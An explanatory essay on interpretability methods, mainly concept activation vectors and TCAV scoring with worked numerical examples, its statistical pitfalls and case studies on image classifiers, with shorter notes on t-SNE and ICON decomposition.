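# Concept activation vectors and t-SNE: two mathematical tools for examining what a neural network has learned

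## What activations and parameters are, and what the two tools ask of them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", by passing numbers through a series of layers. During training, its designers run it on many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until most of the outputs are right. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can print all these numbers, but a list of thousands or billions of decimals shows very little about what the network has learned.

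Concept activation vectors and t-SNE are tools for getting something readable out of such lists. Both treat each list as a point in space. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction, inside one layer of a network, that stands for an idea people can name, such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs, along with a way to test whether a network's output responds to the idea. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is older and more general. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) presented it as a way to place each item in a dataset on a two- or three-dimensional map.

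### One image through a small network

3Blue1Brown's online mathematics lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* explains a network that recognises handwritten digits and is small enough to follow all the way through. A neuron here is a slot that holds a number, called its activation. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, so the first layer has 784 neurons, each holding the brightness of one pixel as a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Two "hidden" layers of 16 neurons each follow, and the last layer has ten neurons, one per digit.

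To fill the first slot in the first hidden layer, the network multiplies each of the 784 brightness values by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The x's are the brightness values, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The squeezing function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that sends very negative totals close to 0 and very positive ones close to 1. Many newer networks use a simpler function, ReLU, which replaces a negative total with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. If a neuron had positive weights on one small patch of the image and negative weights around it, its total would be highest when the patch was bright and its surroundings were dark, so it would detect a short edge. The trained weights that 3Blue1Brown displays look almost random, with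 a few loose patterns, rather than like the edge detectors one might hope for.

Each of the other neurons has its own weights and bias. The network has (784 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 10 + 10) = 13,002 weights and biases in total, which are called its parameters. People often call all of them "weights", including the biases.

The ten totals in the last layer, before any squeezing, are called logits, and each is the raw score for one class. 3Blue1Brown's network applies the sigmoid to them, as it does to all its other totals. Classifiers more commonly use softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A class's probability therefore depends on every other class's logit as well as its own. Kim and colleagues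 use the logit because it is the score of one class by itself.

### Parameters stay put, activations change

When the trained network processes a picture of a 3 and then a picture of an 8, its 13,002 parameters stay the same, but the 16 activations in its first hidden layer change because the network computes them from each picture's pixels. A trained network has one set of parameters and a separate set of activations for each input. Parameters and activations are easy to confuse because both are numbers inside the network.

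Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, the 16 activations that one image produces in a hidden layer specify a point in a space of 16 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but we calculate the distance between two points in it the same way as in two or three dimensions. We take the difference in each coordinate, square the differences, add them and take the square root.

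Networks used in practice have far larger layers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list the layer sizes of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One layer near its end holds a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. One image therefore produces 100,352 activations in that layer, which together give a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. In the first few layers of another classifier, Inception v3, the number of activations runs to a few million.

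If an analyst runs a thousand digit images through the small network and records the first hidden layer's activations each time, they get a thousand points, one per image. The layer's representation of those images is the arrangement of the points, meaning how far apart they are and in which directions they differ.

Parameters can also serve as coordinates. The 784 weights leading into one hidden neuron define a point in 784 dimensions, and the first hidden layer gives 16 such points. All 13,002 parameters taken together define a single point that represents the entire trained network.

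### Directions, boundaries and gradients

An imaginary layer with only two neurons is enough to show the geometry behind CAVs. The neurons use ReLU, so their activations can be larger than 1. An analyst wants to know whether the layer registers closed loops, like those in a 6 or an 8. Three images with a loop produce the points (4, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 4), and three without one produce (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

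A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, adds the results and adds a constant. For these points one could use

score = 3a₁ + 4a₂ − 12

where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. The images with a loop score 12, 13 and 10, and the others score −5, −6 and −4, so the sign of the score sorts them correctly. The boundary is the set of points where the score is exactly zero, here a straight line that crosses the axes at (4, 0) and (0, 3). A computer would find the numbers 3, 4 and −12 from the labelled examples. Plenty of other lines would separate these six points equally well.

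The pair (3, 4) is also an arrow that goes three steps right and four steps up. Its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives an arrow of length 1, (0.6, 0.8), which keeps only the direction. The dot product compares two arrows by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. It is positive when the arrows point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. The arrow (−4, 3) runs along the boundary from (4, 0) to (0, 3). Its dot product with (3, 4) is −12 + 12 = 0, so (3, 4) is perpendicular to the boundary and is called its normal.

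A CAV is this normal, pointing towards the side with the concept. The dot product of an image's activations with (0.6, 0.8) measures how far along the "loop" direction the image lies. It is 4.8 for the point (4, 3) and 1.4 for (1, 1). The same geometry applies in more dimensions, where the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In a University of Michigan lecture, Johnson (2019) draws the same picture for raw colour images of 3,072 numbers each, with a "car score" that is zero along the boundary and rises in one direction away from it.

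So far the example concerns only where the images lie. Whether the network's output responds to the loop direction is a separate matter, and it takes a gradient to find out. The gradient of a logit lists how fast the logit changes as each activation grows while the others stay fixed. Suppose the rest of the imaginary network boils down to this formula for the logit of the class "8":

logit = a₁² − 3a₂

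The logit's gradient is (2a₁, −3). For the image at (4, 3) that is (8, −3), and the dot product with the loop direction is 8 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Moving that image's activations slightly towards "loop" therefore raises the logit, at a rate of 2.4 per unit of distance. An image at (1, 4) is also on the loop side of the boundary, with a score of 7. But its gradient is (2, −3) and the dot product is −1.2, so the same move lowers the logit.

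Kim and colleagues call this rate the conceptual sensitivity. Since it can differ in sign from one image to the next, they summarise a whole class by its TCAV score, the fraction of the class's inputs for which the rate is positive. (Training uses gradients as well, but those record how an error changes with the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed and only the activations move.)

### Decodable and used

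A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, or a linear regression if the property is a quantity. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take readings without changing the network. A probe should be simple because a powerful enough classifier might work out the property itself from loosely related clues, and its success would then be weak evidence about the layer.

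A property is decodable at a layer if a probe can read it from that layer, and it is used if the network's output depends on it. A property can be decodable even when the network's task doesn't require it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose between answers. Probes could still tell past from present in sentences later run through these networks. Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with.

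A boundary can cleanly separate the activations of sentences in different tenses even when moving an activation across it does not change the output. At such points, the dot product of the output's gradient and the boundary's normal is zero.

A probe's failure to decode a property is also weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode it. A linear probe can miss information that a layer stores in a curved arrangement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that the property is absent.

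Fitting a CAV shows at most that a concept is decodable. Combining the CAV with a gradient shows more, because the gradient involves the output, but how much more is debatable. Barez and colleagues group CAVs with methods that generally provide no causal evidence about a concept's role in a network's computation. Conceptual sensitivity measures how the logit would respond to a very small artificial change to the activations. Claiming that the network relies on the concept when it handles ordinary images requires further evidence.

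### A named concept or a map of neighbours

To use a CAV, the analyst first picks a concept and collects examples of it, then tests whether a given layer encodes the concept and whether a given class's logit responds to it. The concept need not be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data, so the analyst can test a zebra classifier for stripes even if its training data had no label for stripes. However, the method can't detect a concept that nobody thinks to test. CAVs have to be computed from activations, because a picture of stripes changes the activations but not the parameters. Only the activations can therefore separate striped pictures from other pictures.

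This all assumes that a direction can reasonably represent a concept. The assumption is appealing partly because the obvious alternative, one neuron per concept, often fails. Single neurons commonly respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues discuss the assumption as the linear representation hypothesis. They cite considerable evidence for it along with clear counterexamples, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

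The analyst gives t-SNE a set of points but no concept. The method converts the distances between points into affinities, which are weights for pairs of points as neighbours, and then looks for a flat arrangement with similar affinities. A setting called the perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours each point should have. A viewer who notices a clump on the map must then look up which inputs are in it and decide what, if anything, they have in common. The map is much less informative about points that are far apart because, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the method works to keep close points close and constrains distant ones only weakly.

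t-SNE works the same way wherever the points come from. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as starting from a table of dissimilarities between items, and one can make such a table for activations, raw pixels or weights. If we trained a hundred copies of the digit network, each from a different random start, the parameters of each copy would be one point in 13,002 dimensions, and t-SNE could map the hundred points. With only one copy, there would be no other points to compare it with.

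The standard linear alternative to t-SNE is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then, among the directions at right angles to that one, the direction along which they vary most, and plots each point by its position along the two. This projection can put points that were far apart on top of each other. t-SNE instead moves each point on the map individually to keep neighbours together, and its axes have no meaning of their own.

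## Stripes and zebras: how a concept activation vector is built and tested

Kim and colleagues worked mainly with networks that classify photographs. Their standard example tests whether a network's logit for "zebra" responds to stripes. The procedure is the same as for the imaginary two-neuron layer and its closed loops, except that each picture has thousands of coordinates instead of two.

### From pictures to a direction

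First the analyst collects a concept set, here pictures of striped things, from a labelled collection or an image search. Concept sets in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, typically contain about 50 pictures (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*). The stripes should appear on many kinds of object, because if every picture showed a zebra, the resulting direction would represent grassland and four legs as much as stripes. The random set is easier to get because the analyst can draw photographs at random from the network's training data.

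The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, which gives one point per picture.

Next, a computer fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The classifier has a list of weights w and a constant b, and it gives a picture with activations a the score w · a + b. Kim and colleagues' software fits a linear support vector machine by default. This kind of classifier penalises each training picture that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Analysts also use logistic regression, which passes the score through a sigmoid and picks the weights that make the given labels most probable. Either way, the CAV is

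v = w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The vector points towards the stripes because the analyst gives the striped pictures the positive label. The two sets usually overlap a little. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80–95%.

Some later work skips the classifier and subtracts the average of the random points from the average of the concept points. In the loop example, the three images with a loop average (3, 3.67) and the three without average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 2.67), and dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as before. In general, the two methods don't give exactly the same direction, but subtraction is 46 times faster on average, according to a comparison that Wenkmann and Garreau cite.

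To check whether a CAV stands for what its label says, Kim and colleagues used it to sort pictures that they had not used to fit it. They ranked the pictures by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of a picture's activations and the CAV, divided by the product of their lengths. When they ranked pictures of stripes using a CAV fitted to pictures of CEOs, the top three all showed pinstripes. The top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" CAV all showed women wearing neckties.

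Kim and colleagues take such rankings as a sign that CAVs reflect their concepts and as a way to expose biases in the example pictures. I would put weight on the second use, because the "CEO" direction evidently has something to do with suits. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. A CAV is named after the label on its concept set, but the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that the label fully describes the direction.

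As another check, Kim and colleagues started from a random image and adjusted its pixels until its activations lay as far as possible along a CAV. The resulting patterns for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies were recognisable. People judge these patterns by eye, so the check can catch a badly wrong vector but won't reveal one that subtly mixes the concept with something else.

### From a direction to a score

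Let f(x) be the activations that image x produces at the chosen layer, and let h be the function that the rest of the network applies to them to get the logit for "zebra". The conceptual sensitivity of the image is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The fraction is the change in the logit when the activations move a distance ε along the CAV, divided by ε. The limit is the value this ratio approaches as ε approaches zero. This limit equals the dot product of the gradient, ∇h, with the CAV, so the computer can calculate it from the gradient without moving the activations.

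The sensitivity describes very small pushes and can have the wrong sign for a larger one. In the imaginary layer, the logit for "8" was a₁² − 3a₂, and the image at (1, 4) had a sensitivity of −1.2. If we push that image a distance ε along (0.6, 0.8), the logit goes from −11 to −11 − 1.2ε + 0.36ε². The change per unit of distance is −1.2 + 0.36ε, which approaches −1.2 as ε shrinks but turns positive once ε passes about 3.3. A push of 4 units raises the logit by 0.96. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) proposed a variant that takes a step of a definite length and records how much the class's probability changes.

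To get from single images to a class, Kim and colleagues count signs. If X is the set of inputs that carry the class's label, then

TCAV score = (number of x in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in X)

Here is the count for five images, with (0.6, 0.8) as the CAV:

| Image | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | no |
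| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | yes |
| 5 | (0, 0.1) | 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. Image 5 counts as much as image 1, although its sensitivity is only 1/25 as large. If the sensitivity of image 2 were −20 instead of −0.2, the score would still be 0.8, even though the average sensitivity would be negative.

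A score of 0.8 therefore means that a small move towards the concept raises the logit for 80% of the images. It doesn't measure how much the concept contributes to the logit. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because the concept may have almost no effect, or it may strongly raise the logit for about half of the images and strongly lower it for the rest. Because the formula counts only sensitivities above zero, a concept with no effect at all on any image would score 0, just like one that lowers the logit for every image.

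Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take size into account. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) do this by replacing each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. They multiply the sensitivity by a constant α and pass the result through the cumulative normal curve, another S-shaped function. With α = 1, the five sensitivities in the table become 0.98, 0.42, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.53, which average 0.71. Image 5 now counts as nearly neutral. A very large α brings back the original count. Schnoor and colleagues recommend setting α separately for each image, according to how uncertain its sensitivity is.

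*Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the open-source software library Captum, applies the method to real photographs. It uses GoogLeNet, one of the image classifiers that Kim and colleagues studied, with 120 striped pictures, 120 random ones and 50 photographs of zebras. The score for stripes was 1.0 at each of three layers. With a different random set, it was 0.98 (49 zebras out of 50), 1.0 and 0.98. Captum's calculation differs from the formula above because it averages the gradient over several points between a fixed baseline and the image. The tutorial also reports a measure based on the sizes of the sensitivities. At the middle layer, this measure was 2.20 with the first random set and 1.08 with the second, while the score, which counts only signs, was 1.0 both times.

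If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the score can only be 0 or 1. The logit is then g · a + c, where g is a fixed list of numbers and c is a constant. The gradient is g for every image, so every image has the same sensitivity, g · v, and either all the images count as positive or none do. Many image classifiers end with an averaging step and a single linear layer, so this applies exactly at the layer just before those steps. A score of 1 there shows only that g · v is positive, and using more images would not change it.

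Pfau and colleagues use the same argument to explain why scores in their own variant became more extreme at layers closer to the output. This is a reason to be careful when comparing scores between layers. If a concept's score rises from 0.7 in the middle of a network to 1.0 near the end, the concept may matter more there, or the remaining computation may be closer to linear.

### Any set of pictures yields a vector

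If an analyst labels 50 random photographs as a concept and trains a classifier to separate them from 50 other random photographs, the classifier will still produce a vector with a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues describe this as a pitfall of the technique.

The reason is geometric. If three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate the points labeled "concept" from those labeled "random", however the labels are assigned. This can fail with four points. If they are the corners of a square, with one diagonal pair labeled "concept" and the other "random", no straight line can separate the two groups.

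In a space of m dimensions, a flat boundary can always separate up to m + 1 points, provided they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). The boundary can be found by solving for weights w and a constant b such that w · a + b equals +1 for every concept point and −1 for every random point. Each point gives one linear equation, and there are m + 1 unknowns, the m weights and the constant. If there are no more equations than unknowns and the points are in general position, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. The boundary where w · a + b = 0 then separates the two sets.

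Captum's tutorial uses 240 pictures to fit a vector, while the layer of ResNet-50 described earlier has 100,352 activations. With so many more dimensions than pictures, practically any way of dividing the pictures into two sets can be achieved with a flat boundary, and most of those divisions are meaningless. A classifier that sorts all its training pictures correctly is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes stripes.

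A better test uses pictures that the classifier hasn't seen. If the "concept" pictures were chosen arbitrarily, the classifier should get about half of the new ones right. If it does much better, the concept pictures have something in common that the layer's activations encode. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy at each layer, on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and rose in the higher layers for more abstract ones such as objects and people. This fits earlier findings that the first layers of image classifiers respond to edges and similar features, which later layers combine.

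Kim and colleagues treat these accuracies as a rough lower bound on where the network learns each concept, since a linear classifier may miss information that is present in another form. But an image's pixels already contain its colour, so a classifier can detect colour from the first layer even if the network has learned nothing about it. Even high accuracy shows only that a concept can be decoded.

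### Retraining and the t-test

To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. Each CAV gives its own TCAV score. They argue that if the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistent across runs.

They then apply a two-sided t-test to see whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

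Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much they spread. The farther t is from zero, the less likely it is that scores with a true average of 0.5 would produce such a result by chance. The test is "two-sided" because scores well below 0.5 count as well as scores well above it.

A random direction has an expected score of 0.5 if it is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. This is because reversing a CAV flips the sign of every sensitivity, so the scores of a vector and its reverse add up to 1 (unless some sensitivity is exactly zero).

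Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold for several tests because each extra test is another chance of a fluke. They divide the threshold by 2, so the usual 0.05 would become 0.025. All the results in their paper come from CAVs that passed.

Passing the test means that the average score over many random sets differs reliably from 0.5, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose the average over 500 runs is 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then t is 0.02 / (0.1 / 22.4), or about 4.5, and the p-value is around 0.00001. With only 10 runs and the same average and standard deviation, t would be about 0.6 and the result would not be significant. Because 500 runs can make a negligible difference from 0.5 significant, an analyst should report the score along with the p-value.

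A worse problem is that the runs aren't independent, because the random pictures change each time but the concept pictures stay the same. The average of the 50 arbitrary photographs differs a little, by chance, from the average of all photographs, and that difference is present in all 500 vectors. The vectors therefore lean in a common direction, and their scores can cluster consistently around 0.6 or 0.3. So consistency across random sets isn't enough to distinguish a real concept from a chance difference in the concept pictures.

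Pfau and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in GoogLeNet. They chose pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated, colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark", and counted how often the test gave a significant result. With Kim and colleagues' procedure, the result was significant every time, at every layer tested, even after correction for multiple testing. It isn't certain that colour has no effect on GoogLeNet's score for aprons, so some of these "false" positives could be real, but it is hard to explain a rate of 100% on both pairs that way.

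Their alternative is a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the labels on the concept pictures, fits a vector to the shuffled labels, and repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real vector's score. The test therefore estimates how chance scores are distributed instead of assuming a distribution. Combined with their own sensitivity measure, it reduced false positives to 0% after correction. Before correction, the rate for textures and sharks was 13%. Changing the test alone removed only part of the problem, since the uncorrected rate for that pair was still 60% with the original TCAV sensitivities.

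Analysts also compare a concept's scores with those of vectors fitted to separate one random set from another. Captum's tutorial does this with four random sets. The scores for stripes were clearly separate from the random scores, and the test found no significant difference between two random sets. Four sets are enough for a demonstration, as presumably are the two random experiments in the sample command on Kim and colleagues' code page, but a real analysis needs many more because the score can change with the CAV's direction. In the five-image table, turning the CAV by 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), would raise the score from 0.8 to 1.0.

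Even a better test couldn't distinguish stripes from anything else that the striped pictures happen to share. It also wouldn't establish whether the network uses the concept. Schnoor and colleagues take the classifier's accuracy to show whether a network encodes a concept, and the TCAV score to show whether the network uses it. The second claim is too strong, because the score still depends on small artificial changes to the network's activations.

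### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for similar concepts tend to point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair. If an analyst fits a CAV for each against random photographs, both vectors will largely represent hair, and both may get high scores for the same class.

To build a relative CAV, the analyst trains the classifier to separate pictures of one concept from pictures of another, instead of from a random set. Detecting hair doesn't help separate brown hair from black hair, so the vector mostly captures the difference between the two. With three or more concepts, the analyst compares each one with all the others combined, for example striped pictures with a pool of dotted and meshed ones.

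A high relative score for stripes means that the zebra logit rises as the activations move away from dots and mesh towards stripes. It doesn't necessarily mean that dots lower the zebra logit, because they might also raise it, but by less than stripes do.

With just two concepts, the second score adds no information. The vector from black hair to brown is the reverse of the vector from brown to black, so by the symmetry above the two scores add up to 1. Likewise, in Captum's output for stripes against random pictures, the striped side scores 0.98 and the random side 0.02, with size measures of 1.97 and −1.97. A bar chart of the two scores shows the same measurement twice, so the gap between the bars is not a comparison of two independent results.

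### Findings on two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied relative CAVs to every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race as concepts, using pictures from existing datasets and an image search engine.

Several results were predictable, such as red being important for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". These results are a useful sanity check, but they can't show much more, because a reader would have guessed them without examining the network. For a stricter check, Kim and colleagues built a set of captioned photographs for which they could estimate the right answer independently.

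Other results pointed to associations that the designers presumably hadn't intended. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", though the networks had no labels for gender. For "ping-pong ball", the scores supported an earlier finding by other researchers that networks associate the class with people of a particular race. A likely explanation is that the training photographs contain the same associations, for instance that most of the people wearing aprons in them are women. TCAV doesn't examine the training data, so an analyst would have to count. The "female" vector may also encode other features that pictures of women have in common, such as clothing or hairstyle.

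A second method supports the "dumbbell" result. In 2015, researchers at Google used a technique called DeepDream to generate images that strongly activated parts of a network. The dumbbells in these images had an arm attached, which suggested that few of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. Kim and colleagues, using just 30 pictures of each concept from an image search, found that "arms" mattered more for the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. The two methods work quite differently, so I find this result more convincing than the zebra one.

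Stripes influenced the zebra logit even in early layers, while the race concept had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" closer to the output. Kim and colleagues interpret scores near the output as measuring a more direct influence on the prediction. Some of the increase near the output could also come from nearly linear layers, which push scores towards 0 or 1.

At one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, the "dotted" concept got a surprisingly high score for zebras. The significance test filtered out this result because the scores weren't consistent across retrainings. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that the test works.

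When Pfau and colleagues reconstructed two of the original experiments on GoogLeNet, every result was significant under the t-test, so the test filtered out nothing. They looked at five layers spaced through the network, which may not have included the one with the spurious dots. Still, one successful rejection is weak evidence that the test works when another group found that it rejected nothing. With their own method, some concepts were significant at only some layers. They also point out that nobody knows the right answer for these pairs, so GoogLeNet might really use zigzags to recognise zebras.

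In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. One was essentially random noise, and the other was an ordinary photograph of something else with changes too small to see. The network classified them as zebras with 100% and 99% confidence, but the pattern of TCAV scores across concepts differed from that for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that an unusual pattern could serve as an alert, though they say it may not be enough for a defence. An attacker who knew about the alert could presumably also try to imitate the normal pattern.

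### A network that grades eye disease

Kim and colleagues' most practical case is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable complication of diabetes that can destroy sight. The network takes a photograph of the back of the eye and assigns a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the same photographs by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Different signs are typical of different levels, so Kim and colleagues could use the signs as concepts to test and knew what scores to expect.

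At level 4 the scores were as expected, high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a concept with no diagnostic value.

At level 1, the mildest form, the score for microaneurysms was high, as it should be, but so was the score for HMA, a type of aneurysm that appears more often at level 2. The network was also known to often grade level 1 eyes as level 2. Kim and colleagues connect the two observations, since a network that gives weight to a sign of more severe disease would be expected to grade some mild cases too high.

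They showed their results to a medical expert, who said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1. They intend TCAV to let specialists who know nothing about gradients see where a network departs from medical practice and suggest a correction, as she did. But this was one doctor's opinion of one model. She judged whether the scores made medical sense, and nobody retrained the network to test whether giving HMA less importance would reduce the over-grading.

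The explanation is also incomplete because the level 1 score only measures the sensitivity of the level 1 logit. A high score for HMA means that, for most level 1 eyes, moving the activations towards HMA raises that logit, which on its own would make the correct grade more likely. The network picks level 2 when the level 2 logit is higher, so to explain the mistakes, one would have to compute the sensitivity of both logits for the same eyes and show that HMA raises the level 2 logit by more.

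## Captioned photographs and skin-cancer images: tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows what GoogLeNet relies on, so its TCAV scores are hard to check. Some researchers have therefore planted a clue in the training data, which lets them work out beforehand what a network can learn.

### Captions as a planted clue

Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each one. A noise setting, p, controlled how often the word was wrong. With p = 0, every picture of a cab was captioned "cab". With p = 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead, such as "rabbit". (One sentence in the paper describes p as the probability that the caption is right, but the paper's examples only make sense if p is the probability that it is wrong.) The researchers trained four networks, each on data with a different p.

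With p = 0, a network can classify its training pictures by the object, by the word or by both. With p = 1, all the captions are random, so only the object helps. To find out which clue each network used, Kim and colleagues tested it on pictures without captions. A network that recognises the objects should do about as well as before, while one that depends on the words should do badly.

They also needed CAVs for the two clues, so they fitted image CAVs to each class's photographs and caption CAVs to pictures that kept the caption but had all their other pixels in random order. The shuffling matters because the word "cab" never appears without a cab when p = 0, so a vector fitted to ordinary captioned pictures would have represented the vehicle as well as the word.

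For cabs, the test on images without captions indicated that all four networks relied more on the object than on the word, and the TCAV scores for the image concept were high. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the word and others more on the object. Both the accuracy on cucumber images without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept rose with the noise.

The cucumber result is better evidence than the zebra result because the right answer changed from one network to the next and the scores changed with it. Still, four networks and two classes give only eight comparisons. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy on pictures without captions is an approximate measure of which clue a network uses. A network that had learned both clues equally well would also do well without captions, so high accuracy shows that the network can rely on the object alone, but not that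 it ignores the words. Putting a wrong word on every test picture would show whether it does.

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps, a popular alternative to TCAV. A saliency map shows how important each pixel in a single picture is to the network's output, often based on the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel. The researchers recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person maps from one network, trained with either p = 0 or p = 1. In each of six tasks, participants looked at four pictures with their saliency maps, then rated how important the image and the caption were to the network, as well as their own confidence.

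People who saw the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For cabs, people who saw maps from the p = 0 network wrongly thought that the caption mattered more. With the p = 1 network, they saw no clear difference between the two concepts. People were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study used two kinds of map, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other did not.

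This is a poor result for saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV scores any better, because the participants never saw any. The task was also easier with TCAV, since the analyst had already named the two concepts and only needed a number for each, while the participants had to judge each concept's importance from highlighted pixels.

### When two features occur together

Kim and colleagues could separate the caption from the object by shuffling pixels. An analyst studying medical photographs usually has to use the images as they are, and some features tend to occur together. In ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, rulers appear more often next to melanomas than other lesions, presumably because doctors measure the moles that worry them.

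A hypothetical skin-cancer classifier uses dark pigment and ignores rulers. One of its layers has two activations. The first, a₁, is 1 for a dark mole and 0 for a pale one, and the second, a₂, is unrelated to pigment and rulers. The logit for melanoma is 3a₁. An analyst has 50 photographs of dark moles and 50 of pale ones. A ruler appears in 40 of the photographs of dark moles and 10 of the photographs of pale ones, so the correlation between pigment and rulers is 0.6.

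A probe for rulers can predict "ruler" whenever a₁ is 1. It will be right for 80 of the 100 photographs, even though the layer contains no information about rulers beyond what can be inferred from pigment. Testing the probe on held-out photographs from the same clinic doesn't reveal the problem, because rulers and dark moles tend to appear together in those too.

The analyst also computes a CAV for rulers by subtracting averages. The average of a₁ is 0.8 in photographs with a ruler and 0.2 in those without one, while a₂ has the same average in both groups. The difference is (0.6, 0), and dividing it by its length gives (1, 0), which is the pigment direction. The gradient of the logit is (3, 0), so every photograph has a conceptual sensitivity of 3 and the TCAV score for rulers is 1. Recomputing the CAV on more photographs from the same clinic would give nearly the same vector each time, so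 the result would pass Kim and colleagues' significance test.

If rulers are instead in 30 of the dark photographs and 20 of the pale ones, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the probe's accuracy drops to 60%. The difference between the averages shrinks to (0.2, 0), but dividing it by its length gives (1, 0) again, so the TCAV score stays at 1. A weak correlation can therefore produce as high a TCAV score as a strong one can.

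*Probing the Probes* (2025) tested ordinary CAVs for this problem by comparing them with deliberately misaligned vectors. The misaligned vectors detect features that help predict a concept but aren't necessary for it, such as the pigment when the concept is rulers. CAVs from linear classifiers often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

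Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, blame these false positives on scoring one concept at a time. Their method, ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), scores all the concepts together. The analyst needs an auditing dataset, which is a set of held-out inputs with a label for each concept and for the outcome that the network is supposed to predict. ICON then splits up the variance of a layer, meaning how much its activations differ across these inputs:

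share of each concept, added up + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

It does this in two steps. The first is partial least squares, a statistical method for finding relationships between two large tables. One table holds the activations and the other holds the concept and outcome labels, with every column rescaled to the same variance. The method finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that rise and fall together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts from each table the part that its weighted sum accounts for, and looks for another pair in what remains. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

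The second step divides the variance of each activation sum among the original labels. The computer ranks the labels by their squared weights in the matching label sum, then adds them in that order as predictors of the activation sum. The top label gets credit for all the variance it can explain, and each later label gets credit only for the additional variance it explains. Statisticians call these credits sequential, or Type I, sums of squares.

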